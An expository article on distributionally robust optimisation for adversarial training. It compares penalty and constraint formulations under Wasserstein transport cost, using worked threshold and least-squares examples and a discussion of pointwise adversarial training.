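# Penalty and constraint formulations of distributionally robust optimisation in adversarial training

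## Worst-case training and transport cost

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) fits a model to perform well under the worst data distribution in a chosen collection, not only on the data in hand. It was developed in operations research, and in machine learning it gives a theory for adversarial training, the practice of training a model on inputs altered to make it fail. In DRO, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution. The adversary can be limited by a constraint, which caps how far the distribution may move from the data, or by a penalty, which allows any distance but subtracts more from the adversary's objective as the distance grows. For a fixed model, duality theory links each cap to a penalty strength, but this link shifts during training because the model changes at every step.

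### How ordinary training fails

Ordinary training starts from $n$ examples, each made of features $x$ (the pixels of an image, say) and a label $y$. Write $z$ for the pair. A model with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ on each example, a number that is larger for worse predictions, and training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the sample:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

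Here $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution, which puts probability $1/n$ on each example.

A training set has three examples with one feature: negatives at $x=0$ and $x=1$, and a positive at $x=4$. The model is a threshold $t$ that predicts negative below and positive above. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and a point exactly on the threshold counts as a mistake. Every threshold strictly between 1 and 4 has zero loss, so ordinary training may return 1.1 as easily as 2.5. If the instrument that measures $x$ drifts and reads 0.2 too high, or somebody adds 0.2 on purpose, the threshold at 1.1 gets one of the three examples wrong, the negative at $x=1$, while the threshold at 2.5 still gets none wrong.

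Neural networks show the same weakness. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and labelled them by whether they fell inside or outside a circle of radius √2. They then deleted all points between radius 1.09 and 1.84, leaving a wide gap in which any sensible boundary would form a ring. A small network with ordinary training produced a lopsided boundary, more exposed in some directions than in others. When they trained a network with smooth activation functions against a penalised adversary, the boundary was symmetric and further from the centre. The greater distance is desirable because 70% of the data lay inside the circle, so most of the dangerous moves go outwards.

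A model trained in the ordinary way can do worse on new data than on its training sample, even with no attacker and no distribution shift. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain this through the "optimizer's curse". For a model chosen in advance, the sample loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. But training picks the model with the lowest sample loss, which favours models whose true loss the sample happens to underestimate. The chosen model's sample loss is therefore lower, on average, than its loss on new data. More data shrinks this gap, but no better use of the same sample removes it.

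### The worst-case problem

DRO replaces the single distribution $\hat P_n$ with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only $\hat P_n$, worst-case training is the same as ordinary training. If it contains every distribution, the adversary puts all the probability on the single most damaging data point, and the resulting model is usually too cautious to be useful. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the use of sets between these extremes to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined this way keeps implausible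 distributions no matter how much data arrives. From about 2013, researchers turned to neighbourhoods, which contain all distributions within some distance of the sample and which the user can shrink as data accumulates.

A neighbourhood needs a distance between distributions, and the one at the centre of this subject comes from the theory of moving earth.

### Moving one distribution onto another

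Picture the two distributions as two piles of sand, each of total mass 1. The transport cost $c(z, z_0)$ is the price of moving one unit of sand from $z_0$ to $z$. It is never negative, and leaving sand where it lies costs nothing. A coupling is a complete transport plan, which states how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Formally it is a joint distribution $M$ whose two marginals are the two piles. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

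$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}[c(Z, Z')]$$

where $M$ ranges over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$.

In a small example, the first distribution still puts probability 1/3 on each of the three examples at 0, 1 and 4, the second puts probability 1/3 on each of 1, 2 and 4, and the cost is squared distance. A transport plan may split the probability at one point among several destinations. But because each distribution has three equally weighted points, at least one minimum-cost plan sends all the probability at each point to a single destination, so we can find the minimum cost by hand by checking the six possible pairings.

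| Sand at 0 goes to | Sand at 1 goes to | Sand at 4 goes to | Squared distances | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 + 0 + 0 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 + 9 + 4 | 14/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 + 0 + 4 | 20/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 + 9 + 9 | 22/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 16 + 1 + 9 | 26/3 |

The distance is 2/3. The plan in the second row leaves two heaps in place, but its transport cost is twice that of the first because squaring the distance makes one long move count for more than two short ones. If the cost were plain distance, the first two plans would have equal costs.

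When the cost is squared distance, many authors take the square root of the transport cost, so their "2-Wasserstein distance" here would be √(2/3), or about 0.82. Sinha and colleagues do not take the root, so a radius $\rho$ in their units is a 2-Wasserstein radius of √ρ. A reader who compares radii across papers without checking which convention each one uses will compare them incorrectly.

### What the cost permits

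The user specifies what the adversary can do by choosing the transport cost $c$. Squared Euclidean distance on the features is the usual starting point. Suppose that near an example the loss rises at rate $g_j$ as feature $j$ increases. With a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of squared distance, an adversary gains most by changing feature $j$ by $g_j/(2\gamma)$, so the features that matter more to the model change more. An adversary with a cap on the largest change to any one feature instead changes every feature by the full allowance. This second attack is more common in the literature on adversarial examples. Sinha and colleagues trained against the first, arguing that in most settings it is reasonable to defend against an adversary who concentrates on influential features.

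Labels need separate treatment. If the adversary could relabel a picture of a cat as a dog, the model would be punished for being right. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with an infinite cost:

$$c(z, z_0) = \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \neq y_0\}$$

In the table above, suppose destinations 1 and 2 carry negative labels and 4 a positive one. The last four plans send the positive example to a negative destination, so their cost is now infinite. The distance stays at 2/3 because the lowest-cost plan moves no mass between labels. Since mass can't move from one label to another, every distribution the adversary can reach has the same share of positives as the sample. This cost therefore gives a hospital no protection against a change in how common a disease is, however large the radius.

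An infinite transport cost can also restrict an attack to part of the input. To model a sticker on a road sign, the user sets the cost to infinity for any change outside a small patch of the image, so the adversary can alter only the pixels inside it.

The transport cost must also grow fast enough with distance. Suppose the model is a linear regression with squared loss and slope $\theta$, and the cost is distance to the power $p$. An adversary with budget $\rho$ can move a probability mass of $\rho/d^p$ a distance $d$. The loss on that mass grows like $\theta^2 d^2$, so the average loss rises by roughly $\rho\,\theta^2 d^{2-p}$. For $p$ below 2, this increase is unbounded as $d$ grows, so every model with a non-zero slope has infinite worst-case loss. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes those exponents for this reason.

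### Why the adversary can use points nobody has seen

An f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an alternative to transport cost that measures how much the probabilities of existing data points have changed. The second distribution in the hand calculation puts a third of its mass at $x=2$, where the sample has none. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sample is therefore infinite, and no Kullback–Leibler ball of any finite radius around the sample contains it. A Wasserstein ball with $\rho = 2/3$ does. Transport cost is thus the better choice for adversarial training, because an altered image is almost by definition a point that was not in the training set.

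Some divergences, such as total variation, stay finite when mass appears somewhere new, though Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that work on DRO often adds a condition that forbids new points. Even without that condition, a divergence does not depend on how far the mass has moved, so a new point at 2 counts the same as one at 2,000. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) illustrates this with histograms of grey levels in images. A pathological histogram is closer to the reference than the true one is in Kullback–Leibler divergence (2.33 against 5.05), because the formula compares probabilities only at the same grey level. The true histogram is closer in Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0).

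### A cap or a price

With the distance in place, the two problems fit on two lines. The constraint formulation is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\ W_c(P, \hat P_n) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; Z)]$$

and the penalty formulation is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P}\ \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P, \hat P_n) \right\}$$

In the constraint formulation, the user fixes a radius $\rho$, and the adversary may pick any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the estimated one. The radius is the largest error in the estimated distribution that the user wants to protect against. In the penalty formulation, the user fixes a coefficient $\gamma$, and the adversary may pick any distribution but maximises the expected loss minus $\gamma$ times the Wasserstein distance from the estimated distribution. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the adversary closer to the estimated distribution.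 Both formulations differ from pointwise adversarial training, which lets the adversary move every example by up to a fixed distance $\varepsilon$.

The penalty problem has a convenient property. The bill is a sum over data points, so the adversary can decide about each point without looking at the others. The inner problem collapses to the average, over the sample, of the robust surrogate

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z}\ \{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\}$$

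which is the highest value of loss minus payment reachable from $z_0$. Under the constraint the points share one budget, and what the adversary spends on one example it cannot spend on another.

The three-point example shows what each formulation leaves undetermined. With labels fixed, we can compare the two thresholds that ordinary training did not distinguish, first under the constraint with $\rho = 0.03$ and then under the penalty with $\gamma = 1$.

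| | Threshold 1.1 | Threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap ρ = 0.03: worst-case error rate | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Cap ρ = 0.03: transport spent | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Price γ = 1: error rate minus payment | 0.33 | 0 |
| Price γ = 1: transport spent | 0.0033 | 0 |

When the threshold is at 1.1, both adversaries push the example at 1 across it, at a transport cost of only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ per unit of mass. The constrained adversary uses its remaining budget to push a small part of the mass at 0 across as well, at 1.21 per unit. The penalised adversary leaves that mass in place because the penalty of 1.21 per unit would exceed the gain of 1. When the threshold is at 2.5, any crossing has a transport cost of at least 2.25 per unit, so the penalised adversary moves nothing, while the constrained adversary still uses its whole budget.

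A constraint sets the size of the shift in advance, but the rate at which a little more budget raises the worst-case loss depends on the model. In this example, the rate is 1/1.21, or 0.83, for the first threshold and 1/2.25, or 0.44, for the second. A penalty sets this rate instead and leaves the size of the shift to depend on the model. That size is called the achieved radius, and it is the average transport cost the penalised adversary incurs.

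The best model can also differ between the two formulations. With $\rho = 0.03$, the midpoint, 2.5, is the single best threshold. With $\gamma = 1$, every threshold from 2 to 3 scores zero, because the penalty for moving a point across the threshold is at least as large as the resulting increase in loss. This tie is partly due to the all-or-nothing loss, and exact ties will be rare with losses that vary smoothly with the features.

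*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, a 2017 preprint that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018, made the penalty version prominent in deep learning. Sinha and colleagues began with the constraint but judged it intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary radius, so they fixed the penalty $\gamma$ instead of the radius $\rho$. If the loss is smooth in the features and $\gamma$ is large enough, the search for the worst version of each example becomes strongly concave, which means that its objective curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere and has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. However, they could no longer set the radius in advance and could only measure it after perturbing the examples. A large $\gamma$ also keeps the perturbations small, and they claimed guarantees only for small to moderate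 amounts of robustness. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) describe the penalty as a common practical replacement for the hard constraint. They argue, however, that for realistic networks, a $\gamma$ large enough to guarantee strong concavity keeps the altered examples so close to the originals that the method becomes similar to ordinary training.

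## How a penalty corresponds to a radius

Sinha and colleagues fixed the penalty γ instead of the radius ρ. How much they lost by doing so depends on whether some γ would have produced the same adversary as their intended radius. For a fixed model, such a γ exists under mild conditions, although several radii may share it. But training with a fixed γ can produce a model that training with a fixed ρ would not produce for any value of ρ.

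### The two identities

Hold the parameters θ fixed. Write $V_\theta(\rho)$ for the worst-case loss under a cap and $S_\theta(\gamma)$ for the average robust surrogate:

$$V_\theta(\rho) = \sup_{P:\ W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)], \qquad S_\theta(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$$

The first identity writes out the point-by-point reduction of the penalised problem. For every $\gamma \ge 0$,

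$$\sup_P\left\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] - \gamma W_c(P,\hat P_n)\right\} = S_\theta(\gamma)$$

The second concerns the constrained adversary. For every $\rho > 0$,

$$V_\theta(\rho) = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + S_\theta(\gamma)\right\}$$

The second identity replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number. Sinha and colleagues state both identities for continuous loss and cost functions, and credit the result to Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016).

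Gao and Kleywegt prove the second identity under a weaker condition on the loss in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Their cost is a power of a distance, and their loss only has to be upper semi-continuous in the data, which roughly means it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The all-or-nothing loss of the threshold example meets this condition because a point exactly on the threshold counts as a mistake.

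They also show that some γ achieves the minimum if the loss grows no faster than a multiple of the cost at large distances. If the loss grows faster than that, both sides of the identity are infinite at every positive radius. In that case, the two sides can disagree at radius zero. The adversary cannot change the data there, so the left side is the ordinary loss, while the surrogate on the right is infinite for every γ.

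### Why they hold

Because the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest transport plan, an adversary who pays γ times that distance is in the same position as one who chooses a plan $M$ as well as a destination distribution and pays for the plan. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\ell(\theta;Z) - \gamma\, c(Z,Z_0)]$$

where $Z_0$ is the origin of a piece of mass and $Z$ is its destination. The plan must start with mass $1/n$ at each example, but the destinations are free because the penalised adversary may pick any distribution. The objective is thus an average of $n$ separate terms, and no term can exceed the surrogate $\phi_\gamma$ at its own example. The adversary reaches this bound by sending each example to its best destination, or gets as close as desired when no best destination exists.

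Half of the constraint identity needs only one line. Take any distribution $P$ inside the cap. Its unspent budget $\rho - W_c(P,\hat P_n)$ is at least zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] + \gamma\left(\rho - W_c(P,\hat P_n)\right) \le \gamma\rho + S_\theta(\gamma)$$

Every γ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even a badly chosen one. Robustness certificates rest on this inequality.

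We must still show that the bound equals the worst-case loss for some γ. Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* by mixing distributions. They study adversaries who can change a matrix of inputs only along a few shared patterns. If every pattern is available, this becomes the ordinary problem with squared distance as the cost.

Suppose $P_1$ is the adversary's best distribution with budget $\rho_1$, and $P_2$ is the best with budget $\rho_2$. An equal mixture of the two uses at most the average of the two budgets, and its expected loss is the average of the two expected losses. The best distribution at the average budget must do at least as well as this mixture. The same argument works for unequal mixtures, so $V_\theta$ is concave in $\rho$. Each extra unit of budget therefore raises $V_\theta$ by no more than the previous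 unit did.

A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at ρ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\gamma^*$ be the slope of that line. It can't be negative, because a larger budget never hurts the adversary. For every other amount $r$ that the adversary might spend,

$$V_\theta(r) - \gamma^* r \le V_\theta(\rho) - \gamma^*\rho$$

The largest value of the left side over all $r$ is the maximum of the adversary's penalised objective with penalty coefficient $\gamma^*$, which equals $S_\theta(\gamma^*)$ by the first identity. So $\gamma^*\rho + S_\theta(\gamma^*)$ is at most $V_\theta(\rho)$. Since it is also an upper bound on $V_\theta(\rho)$, the two are equal.

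Gao and Kleywegt instead solve the minimisation over γ and use the conditions that hold at its minimum to work out how far to move each piece of mass. They then build distributions that stay inside the cap and whose expected loss approaches the minimum. Unlike the mixing argument, this construction also describes the worst-case distribution.

### The penalty as the price of extra budget

The slope $\gamma^*$, which economists call a shadow price, is the amount by which the worst-case loss rises per extra unit of budget. In the three-point example with the threshold at 1.1, the adversary causes mistakes in increasing order of the budget they require.

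| Example the adversary pushes to the threshold | Cost per unit of mass | Range of budgets | Slope of the worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at 1 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.0033 | 100 |
| Negative at 0 | 1.21 | 0.0033 to 0.4067 | 0.83 |
| Positive at 4 | 8.41 | 0.4067 to 3.21 | 0.12 |

Beyond a budget of 3.21, every example is a mistake and the slope is zero. The penalty that matches ρ = 0.03 is therefore γ = 1/1.21. With this γ, the term γρ is 0.025 and the average surrogate is 0.331, because only the example at 1 can be moved for a gain in loss that exceeds the penalty. The two terms add up to 0.355, which matches the worst-case error rate of 35.5% found earlier. A penalty of γ = 1 gives 0.03 + 0.33 = 0.36, a valid bound that is slightly too high.

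Zhu and colleagues split the gap between such a bound and the loss of any distribution inside the cap into two parts. The first is γ times the unused part of the cap. The second is the average amount by which the penalised loss from the adversary's moves falls short of the maximum possible. With γ = 1, the penalised adversary produces an error rate of 0.333, and the gap of 0.027 to the bound of 0.36 comes entirely from the unused part of the cap. When γ achieves the minimum in the identity, a distribution inside the cap is worst-case exactly when both parts are zero.

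As γ rises, the best move for each example gets shorter or stays the same. Gao and Kleywegt show that the surrogate's rate of change in γ depends on the transport cost of these moves. If each example has a single best move, the average surrogate falls at a rate equal to the achieved radius. Minimising $\gamma\rho + S_\theta(\gamma)$ then means looking for the γ whose achieved radius is ρ.

Sinha and colleagues use the relation in the opposite direction. Write $\hat\rho$ for the radius that the penalised adversary achieves at γ. Then

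$$V_\theta(\hat\rho) = \gamma\hat\rho + S_\theta(\gamma)$$

The penalised adversary's distribution is therefore also the worst one within radius $\hat\rho$. After training with a penalty, one can measure $\hat\rho$ and state the model's exact worst-case loss on the training data at that radius.

### Where the match is not one to one

In the threshold example, γ = 1/1.21 corresponds to every radius ρ from 0.0033 to 0.4067 because the worst-case error rate rises linearly with ρ over that range. The curve has a corner at ρ = 0.0033, so every γ between 0.83 and 100 corresponds to that radius.

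A linear loss is the extreme case, in which one penalty γ corresponds to every radius ρ. Let the transport cost be the distance $|z - z_0|$, and let the loss rise at a constant rate $L$ as $z$ increases. An adversary who moves the data uphill by an average distance of ρ raises the average loss by $L\rho$, whichever examples move, so the worst-case loss is a straight line in ρ with slope $L$. The adversary doesn't move the data if γ is above $L$, because the penalty exceeds the added loss, and moves it without limit if γ is below $L$. At γ = L the two cancel, so all uphill distances are equally good and γ does not determine the radius. More generally, Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2019 tutorial that when a loss has slopes of at most $L$, its expected value changes by at most $L$ times the radius.

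With even a small change to the linear loss, there may be no penalty that makes the penalised adversary move the data by a positive, finite amount. Gao and Kleywegt place all the data at 0, restrict $z$ to non-negative values, and use the loss $\max(0, z-a)$ with $a > 0$, which is flat up to $a$ and then rises at rate 1. The constrained adversary can bring the expected loss as close to ρ as desired by moving a mass ε to the point ρ/ε and shrinking ε, but no distribution attains ρ. The matching penalty is γ = 1 at every radius. At γ = 1 or above, however, the penalised adversary does best by leaving everything at 0, and with a smaller penalty its objective is unbounded.

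Curvature can restore the match. In another of their examples, the loss is $1 + z - 1/(z+1)$, and its slope falls from 2 at the origin towards 1 far away. The constrained adversary moves all the mass from 0 to ρ, and the matching penalty is

$$\gamma^* = 1 + \frac{1}{(1+\rho)^2}$$

Every γ strictly between 1 and 2 corresponds to exactly one radius. For example, a radius of 1 corresponds to γ = 1.25, and a radius of 3 to a γ of about 1.06.

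### Splitting an example

The constrained adversary sometimes has to split the mass at a single example. With the threshold at 1.1 and ρ = 0.03, it can move all the mass at the example at 1, but only about 7% of the mass at the example at 0.

A penalised adversary who moves each example whole can't reproduce this attack. At γ = 1/1.21, moving the example at 0 makes no difference to its objective. It uses 0.0033 in total if it leaves that example in place and 0.4067 if it moves it. It can use exactly 0.03 only by dividing the example's mass between these two equally good choices. Zhu and colleagues describe this as randomising among the best moves and note that the constrained adversary may need it to reach the worst case.

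Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of $n$ points, then one exists that is supported on at most $n+1$ points. It splits at most one example between two destinations and moves the others whole. When the loss counts mistakes, a greedy procedure finds this distribution by moving the examples nearest the decision boundary across it first and splitting the one at which the budget runs out.

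Splitting matters less as the sample grows, because the divided example carries a mass of only $1/n$. The attack stays within budget if the adversary sends all of that mass to whichever of the two destinations uses less of the budget. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, this change lowers the expected loss by at most $1/n$. The worst-case error rate falls from 35.5% to 33.3% with three examples, but the change is negligible with tens of thousands of images.

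In some problems the adversary never needs to split an example between destinations. Gao and Kleywegt show that this holds when the loss is concave in the data and the cost is convex, because moving the whole example to the average of two destinations is then at least as good as dividing it between them. Zhu and colleagues give a condition that also covers non-concave losses. If the cost is squared distance and the curvature of the loss in the features stays below 2γ in absolute value, each example has a single best move. If the total cost of these moves is exactly ρ, they solve the constrained problem. A γ that meets both conditions exists for all sufficiently small radii.

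Their condition describes the strongly concave regime on which Sinha and colleagues base their training guarantees.

### Two regression models that change places

The penalty γ that matches a given radius ρ depends on the model, so comparing two models at the same γ is different from comparing them at the same ρ. Least squares illustrates this with simple formulas, derived here from the two identities by calculus.

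Take a linear model with loss $(y - \beta^\top x)^2$, a cost equal to squared distance on the features, and fixed labels. Write $b = \|\beta\|$ and MSE for the model's mean squared error on the sample. Suppose the prediction error on one example has size $|r|$. The adversary gets the most for its money by moving the features along β, in the direction that increases the error. A move of length $s$ raises the error to $|r| + bs$ and costs $\gamma s^2$. For γ above $b^2$, the best length is

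$$s = \frac{b\,|r|}{\gamma - b^2}$$

and the surrogate for this example is $r^2\gamma/(\gamma - b^2)$. Averaging over the sample gives the penalised value and the achieved radius:

$$S_\theta(\gamma) = \mathrm{MSE}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\gamma - b^2}, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{b^2\,\mathrm{MSE}}{(\gamma - b^2)^2}$$

When γ is at or below $b^2$ and the model makes some error, the squared error outgrows the penalty and the penalised value is infinite. The adversary moves each example in proportion to its existing error, so the examples with the largest errors move furthest.

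To find the constrained value, set the achieved radius equal to ρ. The matching penalty is $\gamma^* = b^2 + b\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}/\rho}$, and substituting it into $\gamma\rho + S_\theta(\gamma)$ gives

$$V_\theta(\rho) = \left(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}} + b\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2$$

Model A has a larger error on the sample than Model B but is half as sensitive to changes in the features.

| | Model A | Model B |
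|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity b | 1 | 2 |
| Worst-case loss at ρ = 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.23 |
| Penalty that matches ρ = 0.04 | 6 | 11.07 |
| Penalised value at γ = 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Achieved radius at γ = 6 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Under the cap of 0.04, B is the better model. At γ = 6, the penalty that matches this cap for model A, A is better. As the last row shows, the adversary's shift at this penalty is 0.04 against A and 0.5 against B, more than twelve times as large, because the same movement does more damage to B. With this penalty, B therefore faces a far larger shift than the one the user set out to guard against.

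### Once training chooses the model

Training minimises over θ, so the comparison now runs over every available model at once. The argument below is again a derivation from the two identities. Write

$$m(\gamma) = \min_\theta S_\theta(\gamma)$$

for the best penalised value that any model can reach.

Start with a solution of the constrained problem. Let $\theta^*$ have the smallest worst-case loss at radius ρ, and let $\gamma^*$ achieve the minimum in the identity for $V_{\theta^*}(\rho)$. For every other θ,

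$$\gamma^*\rho + S_\theta(\gamma^*) \ \ge\ V_\theta(\rho) \ \ge\ V_{\theta^*}(\rho) \ =\ \gamma^*\rho + S_{\theta^*}(\gamma^*)$$

Subtracting $\gamma^*\rho$ from both ends shows that $\theta^*$ also minimises the penalised objective at $\gamma^*$. This step does not require convexity, so it also holds for neural networks, provided that both minima exist. In the regression example, B is the better model under the cap of 0.04, and its matching penalty is 11.07. At that penalty, the penalised objective is 0.78 for B and 1.10 for A, so B is still better. In practice, $\gamma^*$ is hard to set in advance because it depends on the model the user is trying to find, so some algorithms learn $\gamma$ during training.

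The opposite direction needs more. Let $\theta_0$ minimise the penalised objective at a chosen $\gamma_0$. Minimising both sides of the constraint identity over θ gives

$$\min_\theta V_\theta(\rho) = \min_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho + m(\gamma)\right\}$$

If $\gamma_0$ minimises the right side for some ρ, then

$$V_{\theta_0}(\rho) \ \le\ \gamma_0\rho + S_{\theta_0}(\gamma_0) \ =\ \gamma_0\rho + m(\gamma_0) \ =\ \min_\theta V_\theta(\rho)$$

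and $\theta_0$ solves the constrained problem at that ρ. If $\gamma_0$ does not minimise the right side, it is not the matching penalty for any optimal model at that radius.

When $m$ is convex, every $\gamma_0$ in the interior of the range where $m$ is finite has a corresponding radius $\rho$. A straight line touches the graph of $m$ from below at $\gamma_0$, and $\rho$ is the negative of its slope. If the adversary has a single best move for each example, it also achieves this radius against $\theta_0$.

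The function $m$ is convex if the loss is convex in θ and the set of permitted θ is convex. For a fixed destination $z$, the expression $\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma c(z,z_0)$ is then jointly convex in θ and γ. Maximising over destinations, averaging over examples and minimising over θ all preserve convexity.

If the only permitted models are A and B, the set is not convex and the converse fails. Under a cap, B is better for radii below about 0.086 and A is better above. Under a penalty, B is better for γ above 7 and A is better below. Radii below 0.086 correspond to γ above 8.83 and radii above 0.086 to γ below 4.41, so no radius corresponds to a penalty strictly between 4.41 and 8.83.

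Inside this gap, except at the tie at γ = 7, penalised training always returns the worse of the two models for the radius it achieves. At γ = 6 it returns A with an achieved radius of 0.04, where B has the lower worst-case loss. At γ = 8 it returns B with an achieved radius of 0.125, where the worst-case loss is 1.83 for A and 2.00 for B. A user can correctly report the achieved radius of the chosen model, but would be wrong to call that model the best for that radius.

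Lowering the penalty can also reduce the achieved radius, which never happens for a fixed model. When γ falls below 7, training switches from B to A, and the achieved radius drops from 0.22 to 0.028.

A third option makes the difference sharper. Let model C have an MSE of 0.75 and a sensitivity of 1.5. At γ = 7, A and B both score 1.17 and C scores 1.11, so penalised training selects C. Yet C is not the best model at any radius. The square roots of the three worst-case losses are straight lines in √ρ:

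$$\text{A: } 1 + \sqrt\rho \qquad \text{B: } 0.707 + 2\sqrt\rho \qquad \text{C: } 0.866 + 1.5\sqrt\rho$$

B's line is below C's when √ρ is less than about 0.318, and A's line is below C's when √ρ is more than about 0.268. These ranges overlap, so at every radius at least one of the two lines is below C's. Constrained training would therefore not produce C at any radius.

Ordinary linear regression avoids this problem because it permits every coefficient vector, including the one halfway between A's and B's. The root mean squared error of that halfway model is at most the average of theirs, 0.854, and its sensitivity is at most 1.5. Its score at γ = 7 is therefore no more than 1.07, which is lower than the scores of A, B and C. At the radius of 0.086, where A and B tie, its worst-case loss is no higher than theirs. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not guarantee these bounds,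 so a gap in the matching penalties can remain.

Gradient-based training of a network usually looks for a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, and the two formulations agree more closely on these points. Suppose $\theta_0$ is a stationary point of the penalised objective at $\gamma_0$, with achieved radius $\hat\rho$. If the objectives are smooth and both the best moves and the matching penalty are unique, then $V_\theta(\hat\rho)$ and $S_\theta(\gamma_0)$ have the same gradient in θ at $\theta_0$, so $\theta_0$ is also a stationary point of the constrained objective at radius $\hat\rho$. However, a minimum of the penalised objective may be a saddle point, or even a maximum, of the constrained objective, because the constrained objective equals $\gamma_0\hat\rho + S_\theta(\gamma_0)$ at $\theta_0$ but can lie below it for nearby models.

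## How each limit spreads perturbations across examples

On a fixed model, a radius ρ and its matching penalty γ produce the same attack. Most adversarial training instead caps the distance each example may move, so the same limit applies to an example whose loss barely responds to a perturbation and to one that the model gets wrong after a tiny change. An adversary limited by average transport (ρ), or penalised per unit of transport (γ), moves the more responsive examples further. The choice of limit therefore affects which models training tends to produce, even when all three adversaries move the data by the same amount overall.

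### A separate cap for every example

In the 2018 formulation by Madry and colleagues, pointwise adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\left[\ \sup_{\|x-X\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta;(x,Y))\right]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the features and label of an example. This is a constraint formulation of DRO if one measures the distance between distributions by the longest move in a transport plan instead of the average cost. The Wasserstein distance of order infinity, $W_\infty$, is the smallest value that the longest move can take over all plans. A distribution is within $W_\infty$ distance ε of the sample when some plan produces it without moving any mass further than ε. No such plan can raise an example's loss above its highest value within ε, and the adversary reaches that value by sending each example to its own worst point. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional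 Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state this equivalence as a lemma. According to Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Staib and Jegelka had already interpreted pointwise adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein DRO in a 2017 workshop paper.

A suitable transport cost gives the same result without a new distance. Let

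$$c_\varepsilon(z,z_0)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } y=y_0\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this cost, every distribution is at distance zero or infinity from the sample. Every finite radius ρ therefore permits the same set of distributions, and every positive penalty γ gives the same robust surrogate, the highest loss within ε of the example. As a result, the constraint and penalty formulations coincide for every model. The user controls the adversary through ε, which is now part of the cost.

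The coincidence has a disadvantage for optimisation, because the cost $c_\varepsilon$ is zero inside the ball and so can't supply the strong concavity that squared distance gives when γ is large. Finding the worst point is therefore as hard as maximising the loss over the ball.

Bui and colleagues widened the family in 2022 by letting the loss depend on the original example as well as the altered one. According to Bai and colleagues, the Bui framework includes TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. TRADES adds the ordinary loss to β times the largest disagreement between the network's output on an image and its output on any image within ε of it. Capping the average perturbation across images, instead of the perturbation of each image, gives a version of TRADES for the Wasserstein ball.

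### Why an average budget does at least as much damage

With squared distance as the cost, the radius that matches a pointwise cap of ε is ρ = ε². If no example moves further than ε, the average squared distance can't exceed ε², so every attack allowed by the pointwise cap also fits the average budget. The worst-case loss under the average budget is therefore at least as high as under the pointwise cap for every model, with no condition on the loss. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, extend this comparison to Wasserstein distances of every order, showing that at a given radius the adversary gets weaker as the order rises and is weakest at infinite order.

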